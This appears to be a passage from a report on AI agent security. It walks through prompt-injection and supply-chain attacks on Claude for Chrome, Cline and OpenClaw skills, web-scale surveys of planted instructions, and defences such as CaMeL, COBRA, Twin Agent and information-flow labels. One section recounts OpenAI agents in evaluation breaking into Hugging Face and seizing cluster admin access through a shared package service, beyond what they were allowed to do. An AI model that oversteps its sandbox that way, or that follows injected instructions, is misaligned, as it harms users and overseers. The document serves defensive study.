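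According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, the May repair narrowed authorization by limiting what a caller could ask for, but it didn't add authentication to check who was asking. For the invoice assistant, this would be like offering a "pay this week's invoices" button that any program on Dana's computer could press. The payment service would receive a valid request from Dana's assistant.

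Manifold reported the gap on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and closed the report because an earlier one, which it said was still open, covered the same weakness. Anthropic's tracking system later showed the earlier report as resolved. But the check was still missing when The Hacker News unpacked the version released on July 7, and no patch had appeared by July 14. The outlet also confirmed a second fault, in which the web address that opens Claude's side panel can switch off its permission checks. Anthropic replied that only the extension itself sets that address. Manifold worried that another bug might one day let an attacker set it.

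Manifold seems wrong to classify the forged click as indirect prompt injection. Anthropic wrote all nine prompts, so the attacker supplies no text, and the fault works the same way with each of the three Claude models Manifold tried. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts the forged click among four attacks on agents that separate teams published in about ten days that July, and attributes all four to one flaw. The attacks may well share the danger of giving an agent access to private accounts, but a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have carried out the forged request.

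### A public issue and a publishing credential

Developers of the coding agent Cline used a second agent, powered by Claude, to sort the problem reports, called issues, that strangers could file on the project's GitHub page. An unknown attacker took control of the sorting agent by injecting text into an issue, then published an unauthorized version of Cline on February 17, 2026. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, this version installed OpenClaw on users' machines without their intending it.

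The attacker needed Cline's publishing credential, which belonged to a separate process that prepared releases every night. The programmer Simon Willison explains that the sorting process and the release process shared a store of saved files. The attacker could tamper with that store from the sorting process to affect the release process and steal its credential. Keeping the credential away from the sorting agent was not enough, because the release process trusted files that the agent's process could change. The GitHub case described by the NSA had a simpler form of the problem, in which one grant covered both public and private repositories.

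This was a real attack, at level C, but its harm is hard to measure. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) summarises a blog post that reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Each download was not necessarily to a separate machine, and did not necessarily cause a loss. Cline called the added program non-malicious, and Willison notes that the attacker did nothing more dangerous with the release. But the program was an agent with wide access to files and commands, and the attacker had put it on other people's computers.

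According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), the researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline privately, received no response and published the findings on February 9, eight days before the unauthorized release. Cline withdrew the release and revoked the credential on the day of the attack. It also removed the sorting agent and switched to a publishing method that needs no long-lived credential, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. That switch limits what a future thief could steal, whether or not an AI agent is involved.

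### OpenClaw and its skills

Personal agents like OpenClaw combine many of these weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw typically runs with the user's privileges and that its main session has no sandbox by default. It can also read and change its own program files. In theory, hostile text in a file, a photo or a search result could lead it to turn off its security features, much as Amp could extend its list of permitted commands.

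Users extend OpenClaw with skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, researchers disclosed a campaign of malicious skills, which they named ClawHavoc. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying autonomous agents, describes how the main group of skills showed users false error messages and persuaded them to run commands that installed Atomic Stealer, which steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Another group stayed dormant until the user made a particular request, then gave the attackers remote access to the machine.

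Later reports put the total at 1,184 malicious skills. This figure does not measure how many people installed them or lost anything. OpenClaw responded by adopting VirusTotal, a service that scans files for known malware.

The skills in the main ClawHavoc campaign tricked people into installing ordinary malware, as fake downloads have done for decades. *ASTELD* presents ClawHavoc as a new class of attack because a skill can do harm through plain-language instructions alone, which a code scanner would miss. That danger is real, but the main campaign is poor evidence for it. Better vetting of publishers would have helped more against that campaign than a model that recognised injected instructions.

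Niu and colleagues report that OpenClaw alone had more than 130 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 2026. To measure how such agents behave under attack, they built SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 tasks. It runs the real agent software in an isolated copy of its usual environment and simulates only the external Google services. Before each task, the researchers plant unique fake credentials in the agent's files. Software then searches nine places for them, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, saved memories and logs.

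The overall attack success rate ranged from 20% to 70% across 15 combinations of platform and model. With GPT-5.4, SeClaw, a hardened version of OpenClaw, reduced the rate from 70% to 22%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was near 22% on every platform, and hardening made almost no difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four kinds of attack succeeded more often on SeClaw. Part of SeClaw's improvement came from leaving out features that attackers could use, such as plug-ins bundled with skills. These results are at level A, and the models are older than the best ones in late 2026. The results still show that a security figure for a model or a platform alone can be misleading, because each changes the effect of the other.

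### An incident with no outside attacker

Agents can also cross a boundary when no outsider has deceived them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident that OpenAI described publicly in 2026. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nobody had directed the agents to do this, and they were trying to complete their evaluation tasks.

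OpenAI had run the agents in separate sandboxes and restricted their direct access to the internet, but all the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. The agents used this service to pass information to one another and to make outside requests they could not make themselves. As with Cline, a restriction on the agent failed because a more powerful component accepted work from it, but here there was no hostile text to separate from the instructions.

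### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

The same paper examines eleven earlier attacks on agents and identifies the security principles each one broke. Three are familiar: least privilege, complete mediation, and the rule that the trusted part of a system must resist tampering. The fourth, secure information flow, requires keeping sensitive information out of untrusted places, even when each request is valid on its own. The fifth, "human weak link", requires designers to account for mistakes by users, administrators and programmers.

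| Attack | What the attack could do | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Put private data in a link that the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT memory, 2024 | Send later conversations to an outsider | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | Take over a user's account | Complete mediation, information flow |
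| Terminal DiLLMa, 2024 | Control a terminal window through a model's output | Complete mediation, information flow |
| AI ClickFix, 2025 | Get a computer-using agent to run a web page's commands | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator, 2025 | Copy personal details from a logged-in website | Information flow, human weak link |
| Amp, 2025 | Add to the commands the agent could run unasked | Tamper resistance, information flow |
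| Claude Code, 2025 | Leak keys through an approved command | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, exposed ports, 2025 | Open the agent's files to the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, leaked secrets, 2025 | Send stored secrets to an outsider | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor, 2025 | Leak credentials after reading a support ticket | Least privilege, information flow |

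This Copilot attack came before EchoLeak and required the user to click. Devin and Cursor are coding tools, and Operator was an OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser.

In the paper's table, secure information flow fails in all eleven attacks, least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and each of the other two principles in two. The paper's written accounts of the attacks add a failure of least privilege in the ChatGPT memory case, and failures of complete mediation and tamper resistance in the Cursor case. These additions raise the counts to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tamper resistance, but do not change the order.

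Information flow gets a perfect score partly because the paper applies the term broadly. In the Claude Code case, secret keys left the developer's machine, which fits the definition. In the AI ClickFix case, the main harm was that text from a web page became a command on the user's computer. The paper includes the exposed ports case because Devin accepted instructions of unknown origin. The category covers both secrets flowing out and untrusted text flowing in, and a firm might need different controls for each.

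The sample is also narrow. Rehberger published ten of the eleven attacks, and Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, is listed among the paper's affiliations. A researcher who specialises in getting agents to leak data will mostly find leaks, so the counts don't measure how common each failure is among agents in general. They record what a skilled attacker found in popular products in 2024 and 2025. The paper focuses mainly on causes and seldom reports how the makers responded.

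The human weak link probably deserves more than two marks. The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had turned off the confirmation step, either for the connection to the ticket system or for everything. The most severe form of the Claude for Chrome fault also required confirmation to be turned off. People turn these steps off to save time, so an approval box is not a reliable safeguard if the product's settings let users remove it.

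### Attempts and losses in the wild

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the most detailed count of planted instructions on the public web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. People then reviewed the matches to remove false alarms, such as articles about prompt injection. The researchers found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about eight pages in a million. They found another 3,312 using two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

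The researchers classified all 15,387 by purpose, and some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
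| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these are very different from an attack on the invoice assistant. In the Common Crawl sample, the websites' own operators had placed about 80% of the injections, often to interfere with programs that collect their pages. Fewer than one in a thousand of all the injections were meant to steal data. Another 157 contained commands, including some meant to delete files or databases.

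The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, which had to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given plain text. In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The average is low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. The tests involved only summarising, not complete agents, so a successful injection might mean only a strange summary.

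Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published the percentage but not the counts, so the increase could be from a very small base. Google found little sophistication in the injections. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and many of the destructive ones looked like pranks or experiments. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

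Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of Forcepoint, a security company. Neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took identical wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. But site owners who copied a popular notice to keep AI crawlers away would produce the same pattern, so repetition alone is weak evidence of organised crime.

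All these surveys count planted text. That text causes a loss only if an agent reads it, acts on it and has enough permission to cause harm, and none of the surveys measured how often that happens. They may also miss the most serious attempts, and none would count the outsider's message to the invoice assistant. Common Crawl does not include private email or sites that require a login. A hostile site could show its injection only to AI agents, and a search for known phrases will miss new ones.

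The confirmed Cline and ClawHavoc incidents show that criminals or vandals have used these routes. But the available figures are for downloads and malicious skills, and we can't use them to estimate how many people lost data or money.

### Which attacks better separation would have stopped

If every model involved had been able to ignore all instructions in outside text, the attacks in five of the eight main cases would have failed at the start, but the other three would not.

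| Case | Would perfect separation of instructions from data have stopped it? | A repair outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Stop answers from triggering requests to outside addresses |
| Claude Code | Yes | Check where a command sends data, as well as its name |
| ChatGPT memory | Yes, though a false fact could still enter memory | Ask the user before saving anything from outside text |
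| Amp | Yes | Keep the settings file beyond the agent's reach |
| Cline | Yes, by this route | Give the release process its own store of files |
| Claude for Chrome | No, the attacker supplied no text | Reject clicks made by scripts |
| ClawHavoc, main campaign | No, the skills deceived people | Vet skills and their publishers |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No, there was no hostile text | Limit what the shared package service will do for agents |

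Some attacks that began with injected text also depended on ordinary software faults. The DeepSeek attack needed a web page that would run code from a chat reply, and Terminal DiLLMa needed a terminal that acted on control characters in a model's output. Web developers have known for many years how to prevent the first fault. Developers could have stopped both attacks by treating the model's output as untrusted, without making the model any better at resisting injection.

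In most of the eight cases, a component with real permissions acted on a request without establishing who or what had caused it. The component was sometimes the agent, and in other cases it was a Microsoft web service, a browser extension, a release process or a package server. The repairs in the last column restrict those components directly, but each one closes only a route that somebody has already found. Cline's agent had to read reports from strangers to do its job, but it did not need to run where it could change files that the release process would later trust.

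## Can the model that reads be separated from the model that acts?

A remote-login server has much the same problem as Cline's sorting agent. It has to accept data from anyone who connects, and it needs broad power over the machine it runs on. Developers split one such server in two, so that the part exposed to strangers had almost no power. Several designs that divide an agent between two language models are based on this technique, called privilege separation.

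### A login server in two parts

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs superuser privileges to check passwords and start sessions for different users. In early versions, the process that held these privileges also decoded whatever arrived over the network, so a mistake almost anywhere in the code could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes a split between a privileged process and an unprivileged one. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process that handles all network traffic. Until the user has logged in, the child has no privileges and can reach no files. If it needs something that requires privilege, it sends the monitor one of a short list of requests. It can ask for a digital signature, for example, but not for the secret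 key that produces signatures. The monitor accepts only requests that belong to the current stage of the login and shuts down if it receives any other.

After the split, two thirds of the code ran without privilege, counting outside libraries. The researchers examined five bugs that had let attackers become superuser and found that the split contained all of them, including some that were unknown when it was built. They changed about 2% of the existing lines and added some 3,000 new ones, and a typical login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

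An attacker who takes over the child can still send requests to the monitor, so the security of the whole server depends on how few requests the monitor allows and how strictly it checks them. OpenSSH's monitor checks the password itself, so it doesn't have to rely on anything the child reports about it. An agent lacks this advantage. The invoice assistant has to pay an amount that appears only in the invoice, so something the exposed part has read must reach the part that acts.

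### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed a similar split for agents in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model, the planner, takes the user's requests and can use tools. Another, the reader, processes untrusted text and has no tools. Developers should assume that the reader could produce any output. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

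The controller must never pass the reader's text to the planner. It stores the text under a name and gives the planner only the name. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the message, store it as $VAR1, and have the reader summarise it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports to the planner only that it is ready. The planner then instructs the controller to display $VAR2, and the user gets a summary that the planner has never read. Willison allows the controller to pass on the reader's answer only when the reader has to sort a message into one of a few fixed categories and the controller has confirmed that the answer is one of them.

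Willison described this solution as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would defeat its purpose. An attacker could also bypass it through the user, with a message that persuades them to copy private data out of the assistant and paste it into a website.

### A plan written as a program

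CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends Willison's pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planner writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, it calls the reader like a function, and the reader returns a structured value such as a name or a number. The interpreter also records where each value came from and can check these records against a policy before making a tool call.

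The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the tools' results. It writes code to process those results, so it needs to have their format in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the format to every tool description in their tests.

For Dana's request to pay this week's Acme invoice, the plan might look like this:

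```
messages = search_mail("Acme invoice, this week")
bill = reader("Find the amount due and the account number", messages)
make_payment(supplier="Acme", account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The search returns Acme's invoice and the outsider's message. If the outsider's message contains an instruction to forward the firm's mail, the reader may well try to follow it, but it has no tools and the plan has no line that sends mail. The reader can only return an amount and an account number, so the outsider cannot add a step to the plan.

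The reader can still return the outsider's account number as Acme's, perhaps because the message contained an instruction to do so, or just because the message was newer. The interpreter then puts the number into the payment call without passing it to the planner. Nikolaou and colleagues note that isolation alone may not stop an attacker from manipulating the data in a correctly chosen tool call.

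A better plan would take the account number from somewhere else:

```
messages = search_mail("Acme invoice, this week")
bill = reader("Find the amount due", messages)
record = lookup_supplier("Acme")
make_payment(supplier="Acme", account=record.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

With this plan, the outsider's number cannot reach the payment tool, although a false amount still can. But separating the models does not make the planner write this plan rather than the other, because both keep untrusted text away from the planner and do what Dana asked.

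Because the whole plan exists before anything runs, software can check it first. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, translates the plan into a map of every path it could take. A program called a model checker then tests whether a rule holds on all of those paths. A firm could require, for instance, a call to the supplier before any payment to a new account. If a plan lacked that step, the checker would reject it before the assistant opened any mail, and would return an example of a faulty path to help the planner write a better plan. The checker handles loops conservatively, so it also rejects some safe plans. One sample rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. Under that rule, the checker would reject both of the plans above, since the amount due is in Acme's email.

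### Control-flow integrity and the choice of branch

CaMeL's split provides a property called control-flow integrity. The term comes from work on ordinary programs, where it means that an attacker cannot divert a program onto a path that its policy doesn't allow. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt it to agents. They define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the values that the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

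Under this definition, returned values can still affect what happens, because a plan can contain branches. If the plan is to pay an invoice immediately when it is overdue and otherwise wait, the due date in the email determines which branch runs. An outsider can cause an early payment by giving a false date, but the assistant still has control-flow integrity because the payment was already in the plan.

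In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering. It matters most for agents that work a computer through its screen, because their plans need many branches. A website may show a cookie notice or a click may fail, and the planner has to write a branch for each possibility in advance. The researchers found that an average CaMeL plan for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, had 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. For screen-based tasks, their adapted version of CaMeL wrote plans with 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half the steps in a plan never ran.

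An attacker can exploit a legitimate branch of the plan. If the plan includes a step to dismiss cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it and land on another website. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the reader's answer, but they found attacks that got past both.

They measured the loss of usefulness on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks without the protection. The split version solved 31 of these at the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The paper's claim that the design keeps up to 57% of performance is based on the five-attempt figure. A user who wants an invoice paid once would get something closer to the first-attempt rate of 28%.

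*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 tasks built around this weakness. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against the screen-based version of CaMeL. Control-flow integrity gave almost no protection against attacks that stayed within the plan.

Their own design, COBRA, adds limits to each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits cover the sites a branch may contact, the operations it may perform there and the values it may put in particular fields. Ordinary software checks the agent's web requests and MCP calls against the current branch's limits, but it doesn't check the agent's clicks.

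The complete COBRA system blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on tasks without an attack. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 of the 199 succeeded, which is good evidence that the protections themselves stopped the attacks. The researchers wrote both these attacks and the defence, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four other benchmarks.

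Like the outsider's email, one group of COBRA's tests changes the value in a field but leaves the action and destination unchanged. COBRA accepts a value that matters for security only from the user or from a source that the plan authorises, and if neither provides it, COBRA asks the user. The invoice assistant would therefore take Acme's account number from the firm's records or ask Dana for it.

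However, the limits can fail if the model that writes them makes a mistake. The planner is supposed to detect that the payment depends on a due date from an untrusted email, and to check with Dana before committing to the plan. If it doesn't, no later step verifies the date, and a false one would make the payment go out early, though still to the right account.

### Patterns for narrower agents

All of these designs are meant to keep a general-purpose agent general. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that such agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. They advise developers to build agents for particular jobs and to give up some abilities on purpose. They say that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger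 a harmful action, and they describe six ways to approach this.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results, though the user's own prompt could contain it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
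| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Change the value behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text, such as the user's prompt, once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps before its removal |

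In the paper's example of the map-reduce pattern, an agent has to find files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. An attacker can write a file that tricks this model into counting it as an invoice, but could have achieved the same result by sending a fake invoice.

The pattern would suit the invoice assistant. With a separate reader for each email, the outsider's message cannot affect how the assistant reads Acme's invoice. The readers would return two different account numbers for the same supplier, and ordinary software could detect the mismatch and stop. A single reader that saw both emails would return only one account number, which would hide the conflict.

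Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through ten applications, from a booking assistant to a tool for screening job applicants. They argued from the designs and did not measure attack rates, so their work shows which attack routes a pattern closes but not how well a real product would implement it.

### Isolated applications

Hostile text can also come from a tool, as with the exchange-rate server that shares a context window with the payment server. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, ran each outside application in its own sandbox so that none could interfere directly with another. But a central model still chose applications by their descriptions, and a model read each application's output before deciding what to run next. Li, Mallick and colleagues showed three attacks on IsolateGPT in *ACE*. Hostile outputs could interrupt a task or take it over, and a hostile description could change which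 applications the central model chose.

ACE, their replacement, writes its plan before it looks at any installed application. The planner makes up the applications the task needs, such as a file reader and an email sender, and writes a program that uses them. A second step matches each made-up application to an installed one. It considers one pair at a time, so an application's description cannot stop the system from using a competitor. Finally, the applications run in separate containers with as few permissions as possible.

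In one demonstration, a user asked for fares from two taxi services, and the second service's application returned a sentence that dictated the fares for both. IsolateGPT repeated the false fares to the user. ACE gave the first service's true fare and reported an error for the second, because the program required a number and the application had returned a sentence. This check would not have caught a false fare given as a number, and it would not catch a false account number.

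ACE never ran an attacker's application on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an application's output tries to get the agent to run one. StruQ, which trains the model to ignore instructions in data, failed in 7% of cases on the same benchmark with a small model. Depending on the models it used, ACE ran an application suited to the user's request in 60% to 85% of cases. InjecAgent doesn't check whether the final answer is correct, but on another benchmark that does, ACE with GPT-4o got between 80% and 100% of answers right. These usefulness figures are for ACE alone, so they don't show how much usefulness the design loses compared with an unprotected agent.

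### Agents that instruct other agents

In larger systems, one agent often divides a job among others. Each treats the agent that calls it as its user, which creates a new way for data to become instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, all protected by CaMeL. The user asked the first agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarising some job applicants. The agent got the records from a database agent, had its reader summarise them, and passed the summary to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. As designed, CaMeL kept it from the first agent's planner. But the first agent's program pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the entire request as coming from its user, so it added a step to its plan, and the agent emailed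 the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that if agents are free to pass results along in their requests, any system of two or more agents that includes a tool with untrusted output can lose control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it on its own.

The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which the planner can refer to by name but not read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends even partly on a tool's output. This design is close to the prepared statements that protect databases, and it avoids the weakness of StruQ's version, which rejoins the two parts before the model reads them.

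They tested the repair on a version of AgentDojo that spreads the tools among several agents, with five models and 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Every successful attack on the separately protected agents was a case of boundary laundering. A system with a proven hole thus scored nearly as well as one without it, which is a reason for caution about benchmark results. The set of attacks was fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without protection.

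Most of the loss of usefulness came from CaMeL itself. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models seem to be better at writing plans for results they cannot see. The tests ran without CaMeL's policies on data, so they measured the effect of control-flow integrity alone. Turning the policies on could block more tasks.

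### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

Most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL in these tests failed because the plan was fixed before the planner had seen any data. Sometimes only a tool's output showed that another step was needed. An ordinary agent would have added the step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths its planner included. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program used the wrong data because it had no branch for that mistake.

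Separating the two models is especially hard for programming tasks, because each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one. To fix a bug, an agent might read the report, open a file, run a test, find that its theory was wrong and look in another file. A planner that had to write out every step in advance would need a branch for each possible discovery.

Screen-based tasks proved more predictable than debugging. Foerster and colleagues gave the planner standard routines for common situations, such as cookie notices and failed clicks, and a way to check its expectations against the screen. These additions raised the number of tasks solved within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60. Such routines help less with bugs, which are often specific to one program.

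Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered a coding agent as one of their ten applications. In their safest design, one model reads outside code and documentation and converts them into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The conversion would probably remove any instructions, but also the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

Fides, a design from Microsoft, calls the planner again after every step but hides untrusted results from it. When Foerster and colleagues adapted Fides to screen-based tasks, it was about as useful as their version of CaMeL. But it used 29.6 times as many text tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL, because the planner had to reread the whole history at every step.

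*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the separation instead. Its planner works step by step like an ordinary agent and can run commands. The reader receives the untrusted text and everything the planner has done so far, and may send the planner a hint before each step. The hint therefore needs to contain only what the planner is missing. In the programming tests, software truncated or blocked hints longer than 100 characters, and a separate detector screened each hint for signs of an attack.

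The experiment used 232 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects, with instructions to write or delete a file planted in the bug reports. Unprotected, GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out the planted instruction in 97.0% of cases. With all communication between the reader and the planner cut off, no attack succeeded, but no bugs were fixed because the planner had no information about the bug. With hints, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and followed none of the planted instructions, at about twice the cost of the unprotected agent.

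Twin Agent relies on an assumption by Hu and colleagues that it takes a long text to talk a strong model into something harmful, so a short hint should be fairly safe. To test this, they ran an automated search for dangerous hints that would fit the limit, then planted text in the bug reports to make the reader pass them on. In single-step tests, the reader complied every time, but the planner resisted every hint. Over whole tasks, however, the planner carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, the attack never worked again. They attribute the failures to chance, but an attacker can get more chances by filing more bug reports.

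The length limit can be adjusted to trade security against usefulness. In tests with limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the planner fix more bugs but also gave attackers more room for an attack. CaMeL doesn't allow this adjustment because it passes nothing to the planner.

The table sets the measured results side by side. In each pair, the first figure is for an unprotected agent.

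| Design | Test | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, run by Hu and colleagues | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Twin Agent | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 97.0% → 0.0%, or 4.7% with adaptive attacks | 61.2% → 62.5% |
| CaMeL on each of several agents | AgentDojo for several agents | 12.9% → 0.2% | Down 21.6 points on industrial tasks |
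| Multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo for several agents | 12.9% → 0.0% | Down 24.8 points on industrial tasks |
| CaMeL for screens | Branch steering | 90.5% → 87.8% | Up to 57% kept on OSWorld, in five attempts |
| COBRA | Branch steering | 90.5% → 0.0% | 97% kept |
| ACE | InjecAgent | 0.0%, no unprotected figure | 60% to 85%, no unprotected figure |

The first two rows compare CaMeL and Twin Agent on the same tasks with the same model, but CaMeL was at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues let its planner try only three times instead of the usual ten to save computing costs, which they say lowered its completion rate from about 35%. Twin Agent's average also hides differences between types of task. It completed more of the travel and banking tasks than the unprotected agent did, but only 66.7% of the Slack tasks, compared with the unprotected agent's 90.5%.

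The programming test also makes the task easier by treating only the bug report as untrusted, so the planner can read the project's files directly. That would suit a case like Cline's, where the attack arrived in a stranger's report, but it would not have helped against the attack on Claude Code, which began with text hidden in a code file. If the files were untrusted too, the planner could learn about the code only through hints.

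Keeping the hint short does not protect the invoice assistant from the outsider's message, because a limit of 100 characters may keep out a persuasive argument but still allows an account number.

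## Can labels on data stop what separation misses?

The outsider's account number looks like any other account number. Only its origin distinguishes it, and an agent can lose track of that as soon as it copies the number out of the email. Information-flow control keeps track of origin by attaching a label to each piece of data. Software carries the label along whenever a program copies or combines the data, and checks it before a tool acts. Dorothy Denning published the standard model of this method in 1976.

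### Labels and the order between them

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a simple scheme with two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A label is a set of these marks, so there are four possible labels: { }, {U}, {S} and {U, S}. Data with the empty label is both trusted and public.

The U mark shows whether an outsider could have influenced the data (integrity), and the S mark concerns who should be able to see it (confidentiality). Data can be untrusted without being secret, like a stranger's web page, or secret but trusted, like a firm's own list of supplier accounts.

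Labels are ordered by ⊑, read as "may flow to". Data may flow to a place that accepts every mark the data carries, so *a* ⊑ *b* means that every mark in *a* is also in *b*. Data labelled { } may flow anywhere. Data labelled {U} may flow to a place labelled {U, S} but not to one labelled {S}.

When a program computes a result *z* from *x* and *y*, the result carries the union of their labels:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ∪ label(*y*)

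A result takes on the labels of the data used to produce it, whether it is a sum, a sentence with a name pasted into it or a model's answer. Software can't trace which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so the output gets the labels on all of that input.

### The invoice assistant's labels, worked by hand

Suppose Dana asks the agent to pay Acme's invoice, and the planner writes a program that has a reader find the amount and account number in this week's mail. The firm labels everything in the mailbox {U, S}: U because outsiders can write to it, and S because its contents are private. It labels its supplier records {S}. Dana's request and the program written from it have the empty label.

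| Value | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Set by the firm | { } |
| Messages found in the mailbox | Set by the firm | {U, S} |
| Account number read from the messages | { } ∪ {U, S} | {U, S} |
| Amount read from the messages | { } ∪ {U, S} | {U, S} |
| Acme's entry in the supplier records | Set by the firm | {S} |
| Account number taken from that entry | { } ∪ {S} | {S} |

The payment tool requires the account number's label to flow to {S}. The number from the mailbox carries U, which {S} does not contain, so the tool refuses the payment. If the program had taken the number from the supplier records, the check would have been {S} ⊑ {S}, and the payment would have gone ahead.

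The check doesn't depend on the wording of the outsider's email or on whether the number is correct, so the tool would also refuse the correct number from Acme's own invoice, which has the same label. This is a minor problem for the firm because it has the number on file. But if the rule also covered amounts, the assistant could never pay a bill that arrived by email, so the firm might accept untrusted amounts up to a limit and ask Dana about the rest.

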